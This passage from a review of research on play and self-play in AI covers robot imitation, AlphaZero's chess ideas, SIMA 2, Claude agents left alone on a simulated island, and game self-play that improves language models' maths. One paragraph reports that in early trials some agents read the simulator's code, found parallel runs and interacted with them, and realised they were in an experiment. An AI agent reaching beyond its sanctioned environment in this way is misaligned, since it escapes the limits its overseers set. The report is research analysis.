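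This is close to what the idea of training for the unexpected predicts, since the model learned to recover from recordings that included mishaps. But demonstrations with deliberate mistakes might work just as well, and nobody compared the two. The model also learned from people's play without playing itself, and it was tested at the same desk used in training. In a follow-up, *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), a model copied a small amount of human play and then produced more of its own. Adding the model's play to the human recordings improved results on 18 manipulation tasks.

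### Chess ideas that nobody had looked for

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, investigated whether AlphaZero's self-play had taught it ideas that chess players lacked. They searched its network for patterns of activity that accompanied particular plans, and kept those that helped another program choose the right moves. They then scored each pattern for novelty:

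novelty = error when rebuilding the pattern from human games − error when rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the pattern better than human games do. Schut and colleagues rejected patterns without a positive score, about 27% of those still under consideration.

In one pattern, AlphaZero provokes a weakness before it matters. In a puzzle, it moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats to the square where a grandmaster had moved the bishop directly. The pawn's advance leaves the enemy king more exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile in one continuation. Chess players already knew about provoking pawns, so the new part is how AlphaZero uses the weakness.

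Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the four combined went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24.

The grandmasters probably learned something, but the study had no group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for odd moves. They also didn't master every idea. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space, but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same theme.

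### Tasks set by another model

Newer systems often begin with a model that has already learned from text and images. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini model to play video games with a keyboard and mouse. The agent first learned mainly from recordings of people playing. Without this training, two Gemini models completed 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the training games.

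The agent then practised without human examples in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. One Gemini model set tasks, another scored the attempts, and the agent trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it went from passing fewer than a quarter to passing all of them, and its average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players. Because the same model scored the agent in training and in evaluation, some of this gain may reflect quirks in its scoring. But the agent also got much further in the game than before when following people's instructions, and built a shelter within an hour. In a separate experiment, practice in computer-generated cities improved its performance on most tasks in natural landscapes.

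Game training also made the agent worse at other tasks. It scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science, even though its training included some of Gemini's original material. Most of the loss in mathematics and science occurred before reinforcement learning began, so the main cause was probably the training to imitate human players.

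*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which builds a training curriculum by choosing the opponent and the world together, because the hardest opponent in general may not be the hardest one in a particular maze. It looks for pairs with high *regret*, an estimate of how much better the agent could have done. A second method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a trained football agent does unexpectedly badly, and found some that involved the offside rule. An agent that plays well overall can have untested weaknesses as well as untested skills.

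When SIMA 2 practices on its own, a model writes each task instead of a person, and the agent still gets a score. In 2026, Cloos and colleagues ran their island experiment without assigned tasks or scores.

### Skills that are rewarded indirectly

One can object that training did reward the hiders for building shelters, because shelters won games. Hiders built them during the first 96 steps, when every reward was zero, but reinforcement learning credits an action with what happens later:

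Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Rₜ is higher than the system predicted, training makes the action more likely. After the preparation time, a hider's rewards total +144 if its team stays hidden throughout and −144 if a seeker always sees at least one of them. Ignoring γ, pushing the last box into place can therefore change the total by up to 288 points.

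The objection is correct for most of these skills, but it leaves open whether anyone expected or tested them:

| Skill | Rewarded? | Expected? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shelters (Baker and colleagues) | Indirectly, by staying hidden | Probably, since the rules gave hiders time to move objects | Yes |
| Riding boxes (Baker and colleagues) | Indirectly, by finding hiders | No | No |
| Trial and error (Stooke and colleagues) | Indirectly, by reaching goals | Unclear | Only in selected examples |
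| Avoiding conflict (Stooke and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes, as a hypothesis | Yes |
| Trying again (Lynch and colleagues) | No, but the recordings contained recoveries | Unclear | No, only observed |
| New chess ideas (Schut and colleagues) | Indirectly, by winning | No | Years later |
| New skills in ASKA (*SIMA 2*) | Directly | In outline | Yes |

Knowing that training will reinforce whatever wins doesn't tell designers what will win, as the seekers' box-riding showed.

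Indirect reward also can't fully explain behaviour that brings no advantage. The best candidate for such behaviour is the XLand agents' habit of avoiding conflict, which didn't clearly help them in the game where it was observed. But the agents had trained on many games in which other players could get in their way, and avoiding those players may have helped there.

The objection also doesn't settle whether a skill is useful outside the game. Reward explains why hiders learned to build shelters, but not why this helped them so little when they had to build one around a cylinder. The XLand agents adapted better, perhaps because their training was more varied, but their new tasks took place in the same simulated world, where objects such as spheres and ramps behaved as they had in training.

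## What a language-model agent learned when given no task

The hide-and-seek and XLand agents learned from scores, so reward can explain most of their skills, at least indirectly. Cloos and colleagues removed that explanation by giving their agents no score, opponent or assigned goal. They left each of thirteen agents, all named Eko, alone on an identical simulated island for thirty hours, then set them tasks to test what they had learned.

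Each agent was a copy of Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 write and run computer commands. The commands moved a body that could walk, jump and stop, and could pick up, place or throw objects. The agent received a list of the objects around it, with their positions and sizes, instead of a picture. The island was about 110 metres across and held twelve small blocks, a rock, a ring and eleven flat-topped hills.

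*Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) quotes Cloos as saying the team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see how agents behave when nobody tells them what to do. But the island's design still suggested some goals. The designers put the top of the tallest hill, the Spire, just out of jumping range. They also programmed the rock to produce new blocks when it hit something hard enough, to test whether any agent would discover this.

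A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After a few hours, the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers restarted each agent and its island every hour. Only the files the agent had written survived. Each agent kept a diary, to which it could only add entries, and a file of knowledge and techniques, which it could rewrite. Each new session began with the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of every diary entry.

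### Four signs of play

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, one in hour 2 and another only in hour 30. Three did it by stacking a column of blocks against the side, and five by using the rock as a step. Four agents built towers of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 never climbed anything and spent nearly every session arranging blocks into pictures on the ground. All the agents started in the same situation, so these differences came from chance and from what each agent had written down earlier.

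Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they took from Burghardt and other theorists:

- **Self-made rules.** Agent 13 set itself the challenge of putting a block on all eleven hills within one session.
- **Repetition with variation.** Agent 1 began with simple throwing and catching. Later it walked away from the falling block and came back in time to catch it, and eventually it had a block, the rock and the ring in the air together.
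- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face. At 16:00 it stood at the four o'clock position as the hour hand.
- **Goals pursued for their own sake.** Agent 10 also set a juggling record and then cancelled it.

The most revealing of these examples is a juggling record that nobody had asked for. Agent 10 had written a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported fifty rounds without a drop. But the whole run had taken 2.4 seconds, and a single throw needed about 2.6 seconds to go up and come back. The program had been grabbing each block again just after letting go of it. The agent noticed that the time was too short and declared the record invalid, although it gained nothing by doing so. It then managed ten genuine rounds in 30.7 seconds.

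To measure play, the researchers had language models read the agents' records. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 rated runs by three Claude models without being told which model produced each run. It scored each episode from 0 to 100 on each sign of play, using examples as a guide. For instance, a person who decides that a ball must bounce exactly three times before every shot at a target would score 50 for self-made rules. On each sign, Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

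For a separate catalogue, a language model listed every episode that clearly showed at least one sign. It found 495 episodes in the thirteen main runs, or more than one an hour. The researchers required visible action and told the model that it was acceptable to find nothing. However, they defined a self-made rule generously, counting any new goal that an agent gave itself. The catalogue also includes an episode that a biologist would more likely call exploration, in which agent 1 checked its notes against the world and corrected its figure for the height of a jump.

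Both the definition and the judge therefore affect how much of the thirty hours counts as play. The evidence that the agents learned something comes from counting blocks and timing throws, so it doesn't depend on the definition or the judge. Cloos and colleagues have published the transcripts and notes, so other researchers can score the episodes themselves. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment yet, and the public response has been mostly news reports.

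### Experienced agents against novices

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals and an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same goals to thirteen novices, which used the same model but had empty notes.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
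| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any hill | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | About the same, and every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

The cut-off is two towers because the island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five. An agent can build a third only if it can get more blocks out of the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

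One novice discovered the trick during its test. It built two towers, announced that twelve blocks allowed no more, and spent its remaining time exploring. It carried the rock down from a hill for fun, noticed that an extra block had appeared, and threw the rock again to see if more would appear. It finished with at least five towers. This supports the idea that aimless activity can be useful, because the agent made the discovery only after it had stopped working on its goal. But it also shows that an agent doesn't need thirty hours to make the discovery.

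Many of the agents had spent hours stacking blocks, but they showed no clear gain in the tallest column, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that play is practice. Cloos and colleagues suggest that a novice can learn to stack well enough within the test hour. The agents improved most where success depended on a fact they were unlikely to guess, such as where to get more blocks.

The novices had spent no time on the island, so the comparison shows the value of experience there, but not of play in particular. Thirty hours of surveying the island under instructions, or of practising throws, might have helped as much or more. To test whether play teaches more than other activities, researchers would need a third group of agents that spent thirty hours on assigned exercises.

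### Erasing one technique at a time

Because everything an agent had learned was in its notes, the researchers could remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest. They chose three agents, deleted every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's files, and compared each edited agent with an intact copy. Each version attempted each of the four goals five times.

Agent 2 knew how to get blocks from the rock. Without that knowledge, it built an average of two towers instead of six. The original twelve blocks are enough for exactly two. The agent's results on the other three goals did not change.

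Five attempts per version is enough to detect a large effect. Cloos and colleagues used a test that ranks all ten results from best to worst. Ten ranks can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and one group beats the other completely in only two of them, so this would happen by chance about 0.8% of the time. The researchers compared three agents on four goals and report four significant differences among the twelve comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about 0.6 false positives.

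This experiment isolates the cause much better than any in the research on animals. Deleting a few sentences removes only the information in them, whereas a barrier that stops young rats from wrestling also deprives them of touch and access to half the cage. The result leaves little doubt that agent 2's notes about the rock caused its success with towers.

This result doesn't establish that play is a good way to acquire such notes. The same sentences would presumably have worked if a researcher had typed them in, and a researcher could easily test this by copying them into a novice's file. The five attempts also all tested the same agent's notes, so they show that the note mattered to agent 2, but not how often thirty free hours produce a note as useful.

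### When the notes are wrong

Some experienced agents did worse than the novices. Agent 7 knew how to get extra blocks but was still one of the weakest tower builders in its group. Its notes contained the false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues report on their project page that this belief reduced the number of towers by an order of magnitude. In the editing experiment, deleting the claim significantly increased the height of agent 7's tallest tower.

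Agent 12's mistake lasted even longer. It recorded as "verified" that a jump raised its body by about 2 centimetres, whereas agent 1 measured a rise of about 6.5 metres. Agent 12 may have read its position before it left the ground. Based on this error, it advised its later self that climbing was a dead end and not worth the time. It never went onto a hill, either in its thirty hours or in the tests.

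Agent 10 had also recorded its false juggling result as a success, but it corrected the mistake because it kept juggling and eventually got a result that made no sense. Agent 12 stopped trying to climb, so it never saw evidence against its belief. Free activity can therefore correct beliefs about things an agent keeps doing, but it gives little protection against a false belief that makes the agent stop. An assigned task might have helped, because an agent told to climb would have had to jump again.

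Cloos and colleagues found that different agents held different false beliefs, and they suggest letting agents share their discoveries. Sharing might have helped agent 12, since the other agents climbed hills by jumping, but it could also spread one agent's confidently held false belief to all the others.

### The throw that the designers did not know about

The designers deliberately built the trick with the rock into the island, but they did not know that an agent could throw a block much higher mid-jump.

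Agent 1 made this discovery in hour 6. A block thrown straight up from the ground reached 19.55 metres, less than half a metre below the top of the Spire. The agent then threw a block 0.2 seconds after starting a jump. It had predicted about 26 metres, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suggested that the block had picked up some of the body's upward speed, and tested this with a throw on the way down. That throw should still beat one from the ground if the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, but should do worse if the block picked up the body's speed, which would now be downward. The block reached only 16.27 metres, so the agent accepted its explanation.

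The island's program confirms that the agent was right. It calculates the speed and direction of a thrown object as

velocity of object = throw speed × direction + 6 upwards + 0.35 × velocity of body

with speeds in metres per second and the throw speed limited to 10. A throw straight up from the ground therefore starts at 10 + 6 = 16. If the body is rising at 10 metres per second, the throw starts at 19.5. Height increases with the square of the starting speed, so the block rises about 1.5 times as far above the point of release (19.5² ÷ 16² ≈ 1.49). If the body is falling at the same speed, the block starts at 12.5 and rises only about 0.6 times as far.

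Six of the thirteen Opus agents made this discovery, in hours 5, 5, 6, 13, 13 and 23. The researchers counted an agent only if it explained that the block inherits the body's velocity and ran a test that ruled out other explanations. None of the 26 agents on two smaller Claude models, thirteen on each, made the discovery, but they ran for only ten hours, and only three of the Opus agents had made it by then.

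When the researchers deleted the technique from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But when it was free to choose its method, it got more objects onto the Spire than before. Cloos and colleagues think it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

The designers did not foresee the technique, partly because of how they had made the island. They had described the world in general terms to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Codex added the rule about the body's velocity without being asked. Someone who had read the program closely could have predicted the technique. The agents could not read it, because the researchers had restricted them to the island and their own files. In early trials without this restriction, some agents read the program, while others found parallel runs and began interacting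 with them. Some also worked out that they were in an experiment. Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent's freedom to choose its own activities can conflict with following instructions, and that play needs extra monitoring.

Agent 1 may also not have been playing when it made the discovery. It was trying to explain a measurement it had not expected. This was exploration by Pisula's distinction, since the agent was reducing uncertainty. The throw is good evidence that an agent can learn something useful and unexpected without an assigned task, but weaker evidence that games and make-believe taught it anything.

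### How much the instructions contributed

An agent told that it is curious and easily bored may explore only because it is following instructions. The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the text file that described this character, and cut the other instructions they had added to little more than where to find the agents' files and the island's controls. The researchers found no clear difference in the range of activities between these agents and the earlier ones.

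This makes it unlikely that the description of a curious character produced the whole effect. But the researchers compared only the range of activities in these five runs, not how playful the agents were or how well they did on the four goals. The character may still have affected how much the agents learned.

The description wasn't enough to make every model active either. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full instructions and did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents made a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reached the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time editing files and resting. These agents also ran in different coding programs, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

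Even in the reduced version, any agent that stopped got an automatic message to continue. Cloos and colleagues stress that the agents did not simply wait, but they often did once the hourly restarts were removed. The agents were therefore less self-starting than a kitten. Their behaviour still needs explaining, because a message to continue contains no instruction to build a clock face.

The instructions in the memory files matter most for the claim about learning. In them, the researchers told the agents to record whatever would help them later, to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, and to rewrite a belief as soon as they had disproved it. Agent 1 followed this advice when it carefully tested the mid-jump throw, and agent 10 did when it corrected its juggling notes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Norelli told MIT Technology Review that AI lacks a machine that learns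 without demonstrations or rewards. Nobody provided either on the island, but the researchers did teach the agents how to take notes, and the agents could learn from one hour to the next only through those notes.

### Learning without training

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed. An experienced agent was the same model as a novice but had more notes to read, and it lost its skill without them. For play to train a model as self-play trained AlphaZero, the model has to keep the skill without the notes.

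Notes also limit the skills an agent can acquire. They can record a fact, a recipe or a short program, but they can't make an agent more fluent at something it already knows how to do. That may be another reason hours of stacking added so little to the height of the tallest columns. The practice hypothesis is about fluency, so this experiment hardly tests it. The files also grew at a roughly steady rate because the agents rarely deleted anything. In much longer runs, the notes would eventually become too long for the model to read at once.

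All the tests took place on the island where the agents had spent their thirty hours, with every hill in the same position. Agent 9's notes include a ten-step route up the Spire with coordinates for each step. The route would help it get objects onto this Spire but would be useless on any other island. The rule about throwing while rising would still work on an island with different hills if the physics were the same. Researchers could separate the two kinds of knowledge by first moving the hills and then changing the physics. Changing the physics would also show whether experienced agents test their old notes or trust them, as agent 12 did.

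## Whether self-play improves skills outside the game

Unlike the island agents' notes, self-play changes the model itself, so the model keeps what it learns after the game ends. Language models also allow a harder test of transfer than the agents in hide-and-seek or XLand did, because a model that plays poker by writing can also write answers to maths problems.

### Three games and one reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three games for two players: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which the players trade goods such as wheat and wood that are worth different amounts to each of them. A round of training works like this:

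1. A program shows the model the position as text and tells it which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, then its move.
3. The same model, now told that it is the other player, replies. They continue until the game ends.
4. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. There is no reward for good reasoning or for any single move.
5. Training makes everything a player wrote more likely if the result was better than usual for that player, and less likely if it was worse.

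A *baseline*, b, records what is usual. The researchers kept a separate one for each role in each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here R is the result and α is 0.95, so each game moves the baseline 5% of the way towards the latest result. A is the *advantage*, which sets how strongly training changes the model and in which direction.

Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses scores 0.4 on average and the second −0.4. A draw scores 0, so its advantage is −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second, and training slightly discourages the first player's moves and slightly encourages the second's. With a single baseline of 0 for both players, the model would learn nothing from the draw. By the end of training, the first player was in fact winning about 62% of the games the model played against itself.

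### From a poker bet to a maths problem

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a pack of three: a jack, a queen and a king. If one player bets another chip, the other can fold and lose the chip already paid, or call and compare cards. Calling wins or loses two chips. If p is the chance of having the higher card, then

value of calling = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

value of folding = −1

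Calling is better than folding when 4p − 2 is greater than −1, or when p, the chance of winning, is above one quarter. A player with the jack should therefore always fold, and a player with the king should always call. With the queen, the better choice depends on how often the opponent bluffs. If the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack a fraction q of the time, the queen wins with probability q/(1 + q), so calling is better when q is above one third.

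The same comparison between a known value and an average is useful in mathematics. Suppose you roll a die and can either keep the number or replace it with a second roll. A second roll averages 3.5, so it's best to keep a 4, 5 or 6. You keep the first roll half the time, and those rolls average 5, so the best strategy averages ½ × 5 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25.

Liu and colleagues present a solution in which their model calculates averages this way, perhaps a habit from poker, but the solution contains a mistake. The task is to find the average of A + BC + DEF over every way of assigning six given numbers to the letters. The numbers add up to −2, so each letter averages −1/3, and the model multiplies these averages to get −1/3 + 1/9 − 1/27 = −7/27. Multiplying averages is safe only when the quantities are independent, and here a number used for B can't also be used for C. If the only numbers were 1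 and −1, each letter would average 0, but BC would always be −1.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions included an expected-value calculation. The figures for splitting a problem into cases were 72% and 71%, which Liu and colleagues call near-perfect transfer. But people and models split maths problems into cases whether or not they play poker, so similar percentages don't show that the habit came from the game, and test scores are better evidence.

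### Scores in mathematics and science

The researchers tested each model on eight sets of questions. Six were mathematical, from school competitions to university-level problems, and the other two covered science and a range of academic subjects. They also trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

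| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are *base models*, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two had been trained to follow instructions or had learned to reason at length from a stronger model, and they gained 2 points or less. The DeepSeek model had less room to improve, but Llama started with the lowest score, so a high starting score can't explain its small gain.

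The smallest base model's gain is unlikely to be luck, because three training runs with different random seeds averaged 44.5, give or take half a point. The imitating model still averaged 39.7 when trained on 52,000 games instead of 25,000, so more examples didn't close the gap.

Liu and colleagues write that self-play beat imitation on all eight tests, but their results for Llama contradict this. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Llama scored 51.8% after imitation and 49.8% after self-play. On a set of olympiad problems, it scored 19.1% after imitation and 17.3% after self-play.

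The researchers also compared training on games with ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 46.0 after the maths training, only slightly more than after the games. Training on maths and then on games raised the average to about 48, so the games added a small improvement of about two points beyond what the maths training had achieved.

### Stronger players without better reasoning

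An experiment with poker alone suggests that the models' reasoning did not improve just because they got better at the games. Qwen3-4B-Base trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, instead of against itself. It lost every game at first and later won 62.5% of them, but its average on the eight tests ended at 33.4, slightly below where it had started. With a Mistral model as the opponent, the average fell to 29.6. Training against random moves made performance collapse. Self-play at poker raised the average to 43.4.

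Liu and colleagues think that a fixed opponent has weaknesses a model can learn to exploit, while a copy of itself keeps adapting. Throughout training, the self-playing model won only 51% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version. Based on the formula for the advantage, a strong fixed opponent may also cause a second problem. When a model loses every game, its baseline approaches −1 and its advantage approaches 0, so it has almost nothing to learn from. That could explain a slow start, but not a final score below the model's original score.

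The researchers also trained specialists on one game each and tested them on unfamiliar games. In Pig Dice, a player can keep rolling a die to collect points but loses the turn's points on a 1. With k points at stake, another roll gains 20/6 points on average and loses k/6, so a player should stop at about 20. Poker requires similar reasoning. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games against the other two specialists, while the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

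The pattern almost disappears when the specialists play a common opponent. All three beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 98% of games at Pig Dice, and so did an instruction-tuned model without this game training. The three specialists won between 26% and 28% of games at Snake, which Liu and colleagues expected to suit the noughts-and-crosses specialist. Training on all three games did help. The resulting model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini across the three training games and three new ones, compared with 52.9% for the best specialist and 57.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

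Results on larger versions of the training games are clearer evidence that the models had learned more than fixed moves. On a 5×5 board, in poker with five cards and in a negotiation over eight goods, the self-play model averaged 36.1% against Gemini, while the imitating model, which had done fairly well on the original versions, averaged 18.4%.

### When the model stops reasoning

Without the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per move to little more than the word "bet", and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. With them, it kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters per move and its scores rose.

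Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. If the first player usually wins and there is no baseline, training reinforces nearly everything the first player writes, good or bad, and discourages nearly everything the second player writes, so careful reasoning gets little more credit than careless reasoning. Both versions used the same reward, so the reward for winning can't explain why the reasoning continued in only one of them. Whether self-play improved or ruined the model's mathematics depended on the baseline, which is unrelated to mathematics.

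### Rewarding how a model reasons

A model can win at poker by learning that kings beat queens, which is useless for algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that a reward for winning can't distinguish such tricks from reasoning that would work elsewhere, such as listing the cases and comparing their average payoffs. They therefore changed the advantage to

new advantage = A × φ + β × ψ

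GPT-4 gives both scores based on the model's reasoning. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent over the game. The researchers set β to 0.2.

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss −1.4. A win or loss based on card lore, with φ and ψ both at 0, now counts for 0. With the best possible reasoning, a win counts for 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and a loss for −1.4 + 0.2 = −1.2. The first term therefore makes the model learn mainly from the games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost them. Only the second term rewards a style of reasoning directly.

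Feng and colleagues compared their method with their own run of SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Test | Before training | SPIRAL | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Minerva (university-level science) | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

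The improvements over SPIRAL on the competition tests amount to only three more correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024 and six more out of 40 on this AMC set. On programming, rewarding only wins produced nearly all of the gain.

SPIRAL also did much worse in this run than Liu and colleagues had reported. The average score over the same eight tests was about 33 before training, 37.5 after SPIRAL and 43 after the new method, which is slightly below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues had reported for SPIRAL. Differences in how the two teams ran the tests may explain some of this, but it is hard to credit the new method with fixing a weakness that is much smaller in the original results.

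Five human raters also judged samples of reasoning from the games without knowing which model had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated abstraction at 2.5 for the untrained model, 3.2 for SPIRAL and 4.1 for STRATAGEM. A reward for winning had therefore already made the reasoning more abstract, which counts against the strong form of the criticism. Feng and colleagues were right that this reward leaves room for improvement, though the raters were looking for much the same qualities that GPT-4 had rewarded.

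### More games, or a different kind of game

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, thought that three games were too few. They used one language model to invent the rules of new games and another to program them. A model from a different family then programmed the same rules independently, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two programs gave different results. This added 26 games to the original three, and the researchers expanded all 29 into 336 variants.

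A running average for each role would be unreliable here, because training visits each variant only a few times. The researchers instead combined the results of other recent plays of the same variant with a prediction from similar variants:

b = (K × average of the other plays + κ × prediction) ÷ (K + κ)

With five plays of a variant, K is 4. They also set κ to 4, so the two sources have equal weight.

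Their model first imitated the larger Qwen3-32B playing the games, then played against itself. Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play added another 2.4 points. With SPIRAL's kind of baseline, self-play on the new games added only 0.2 points.

The games also account for only part of the improvement. Imitating Qwen3-32B on logic puzzles, tracking tasks and maths problems instead raised the average to 60.8, compared with 60.6 for the original three games. The new games raised it about two points higher than either, mostly through better results in mathematics, perhaps because many of them involve arithmetic in scoring hands or goods. Variety does seem to help. With the same amount of training data, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. This is better evidence for variety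 than XLand provided, because the researchers changed the number of games and little else.

Two other systems replace the board or cards with questions that the model sets itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes short programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers. In Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, the model reads a document and writes a question that the document answers. It then has to answer the question without seeing the document. The question-setter's reward depends on how evenly the answers split between right and wrong:

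reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

Here v is the variance of the answers, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If four of eight attempts are right, v is 0.25 and the reward is 1. The reward falls to about 0.37 if seven are right and to about 0.04 if all eight are. To keep its reward high, the setter has to find harder questions as the solver improves.

Models that invent both questions and answers start to learn their own errors, a problem SPICE prevents by using documents. The *SPICE* paper cites an earlier system, R-Zero, in which the share of correct answers in the training material dropped from 79% to 63%. In the paper's own comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE raised the average over 11 tests from 35.8 to 44.9, while Absolute Zero and a version of SPICE without documents each raised it to 40.7.

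Absolute Zero is a more interesting result for transfer than SPICE, although its gain was smaller. SPICE used documents about mathematics and other academic subjects, so its questions resembled the tests much more closely than a game of poker does. Absolute Zero trained only on programming tasks, yet its MATH500 score rose from 68.2% to 76.2%. Its score on BBEH, a collection of difficult general reasoning problems, rose only from 8.1% to 8.3%.

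### Models that gained nothing

Transfer fails on some models even when the training is the same. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the score of Mistral-Nemo, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 43.1 to 42.7 after imitation training on the three SPIRAL games. Training on the new games raised the score to 47.9, but training on material without games raised it to 53.7.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, found similarly mixed results. They had specialised programs learn four board games through self-play, then turned the programs' analysis of possible moves into training data for language models. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six maths tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, while Llama-3.1-8B's went from 19.5 to 19.2. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B raised its win rate on unfamiliar boards from 54% to 63%, but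 its maths average stayed at 75.

Expert play may not be necessary. When Molfetta and colleagues replaced the game programs with a simple bot that followed fixed rules, Qwen3-4B-Base still reached 33.9 in mathematics, keeping nearly four fifths of the gain without any self-play. Perhaps a base model benefits most from practice at reading a position, comparing options and finishing with a clear answer, and who chose the moves matters less. Such practice might only bring out skill that the model already has.

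Training on a game about mathematics doesn't guarantee large gains in mathematics. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a model solves a problem and then faces a critic that may point out a real mistake or invent one. The model has to decide whether to change its answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training, 49.0% after one round and 51.7% after two.

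*Game2Real-Bench* (2026) showed models a solved game before asking them about real-world images, which lowered their accuracy by 1.34 points on average. The models saw an example but did no training, so the result is weak evidence about self-play, but it does show that game material can reduce accuracy on real-world questions.

The largest positive results come from the same few base models, and even these models' scores before training are uncertain. Untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% on MATH500 in SPIRAL, 68.2% in SPICE, 65.8% in STRATAGEM and 56.4% in the study by Molfetta and colleagues. Prompts and sampling methods can cause differences this large in a base model, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Part of any gain may also come from learning to present answers in the form a test expects.

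### Unrewarded, but expected and tested

In SPIRAL, the models improved at mathematics even though they got no reward for solving maths problems. Liu and colleagues had anticipated such gains. They picked noughts and crosses, poker and negotiation because they hoped each would train a kind of reasoning that is useful elsewhere, and they chose eight tests to look for the gains.

The other systems are less clear examples of unintended skills, because STRATAGEM rewards abstract reasoning directly and SPICE rewards correct answers to academic questions. Feng and colleagues also compared five values of β on their maths, science and programming tests. The value they used, 0.2, did best on most of those tests, so their choice of setting also favoured transfer.

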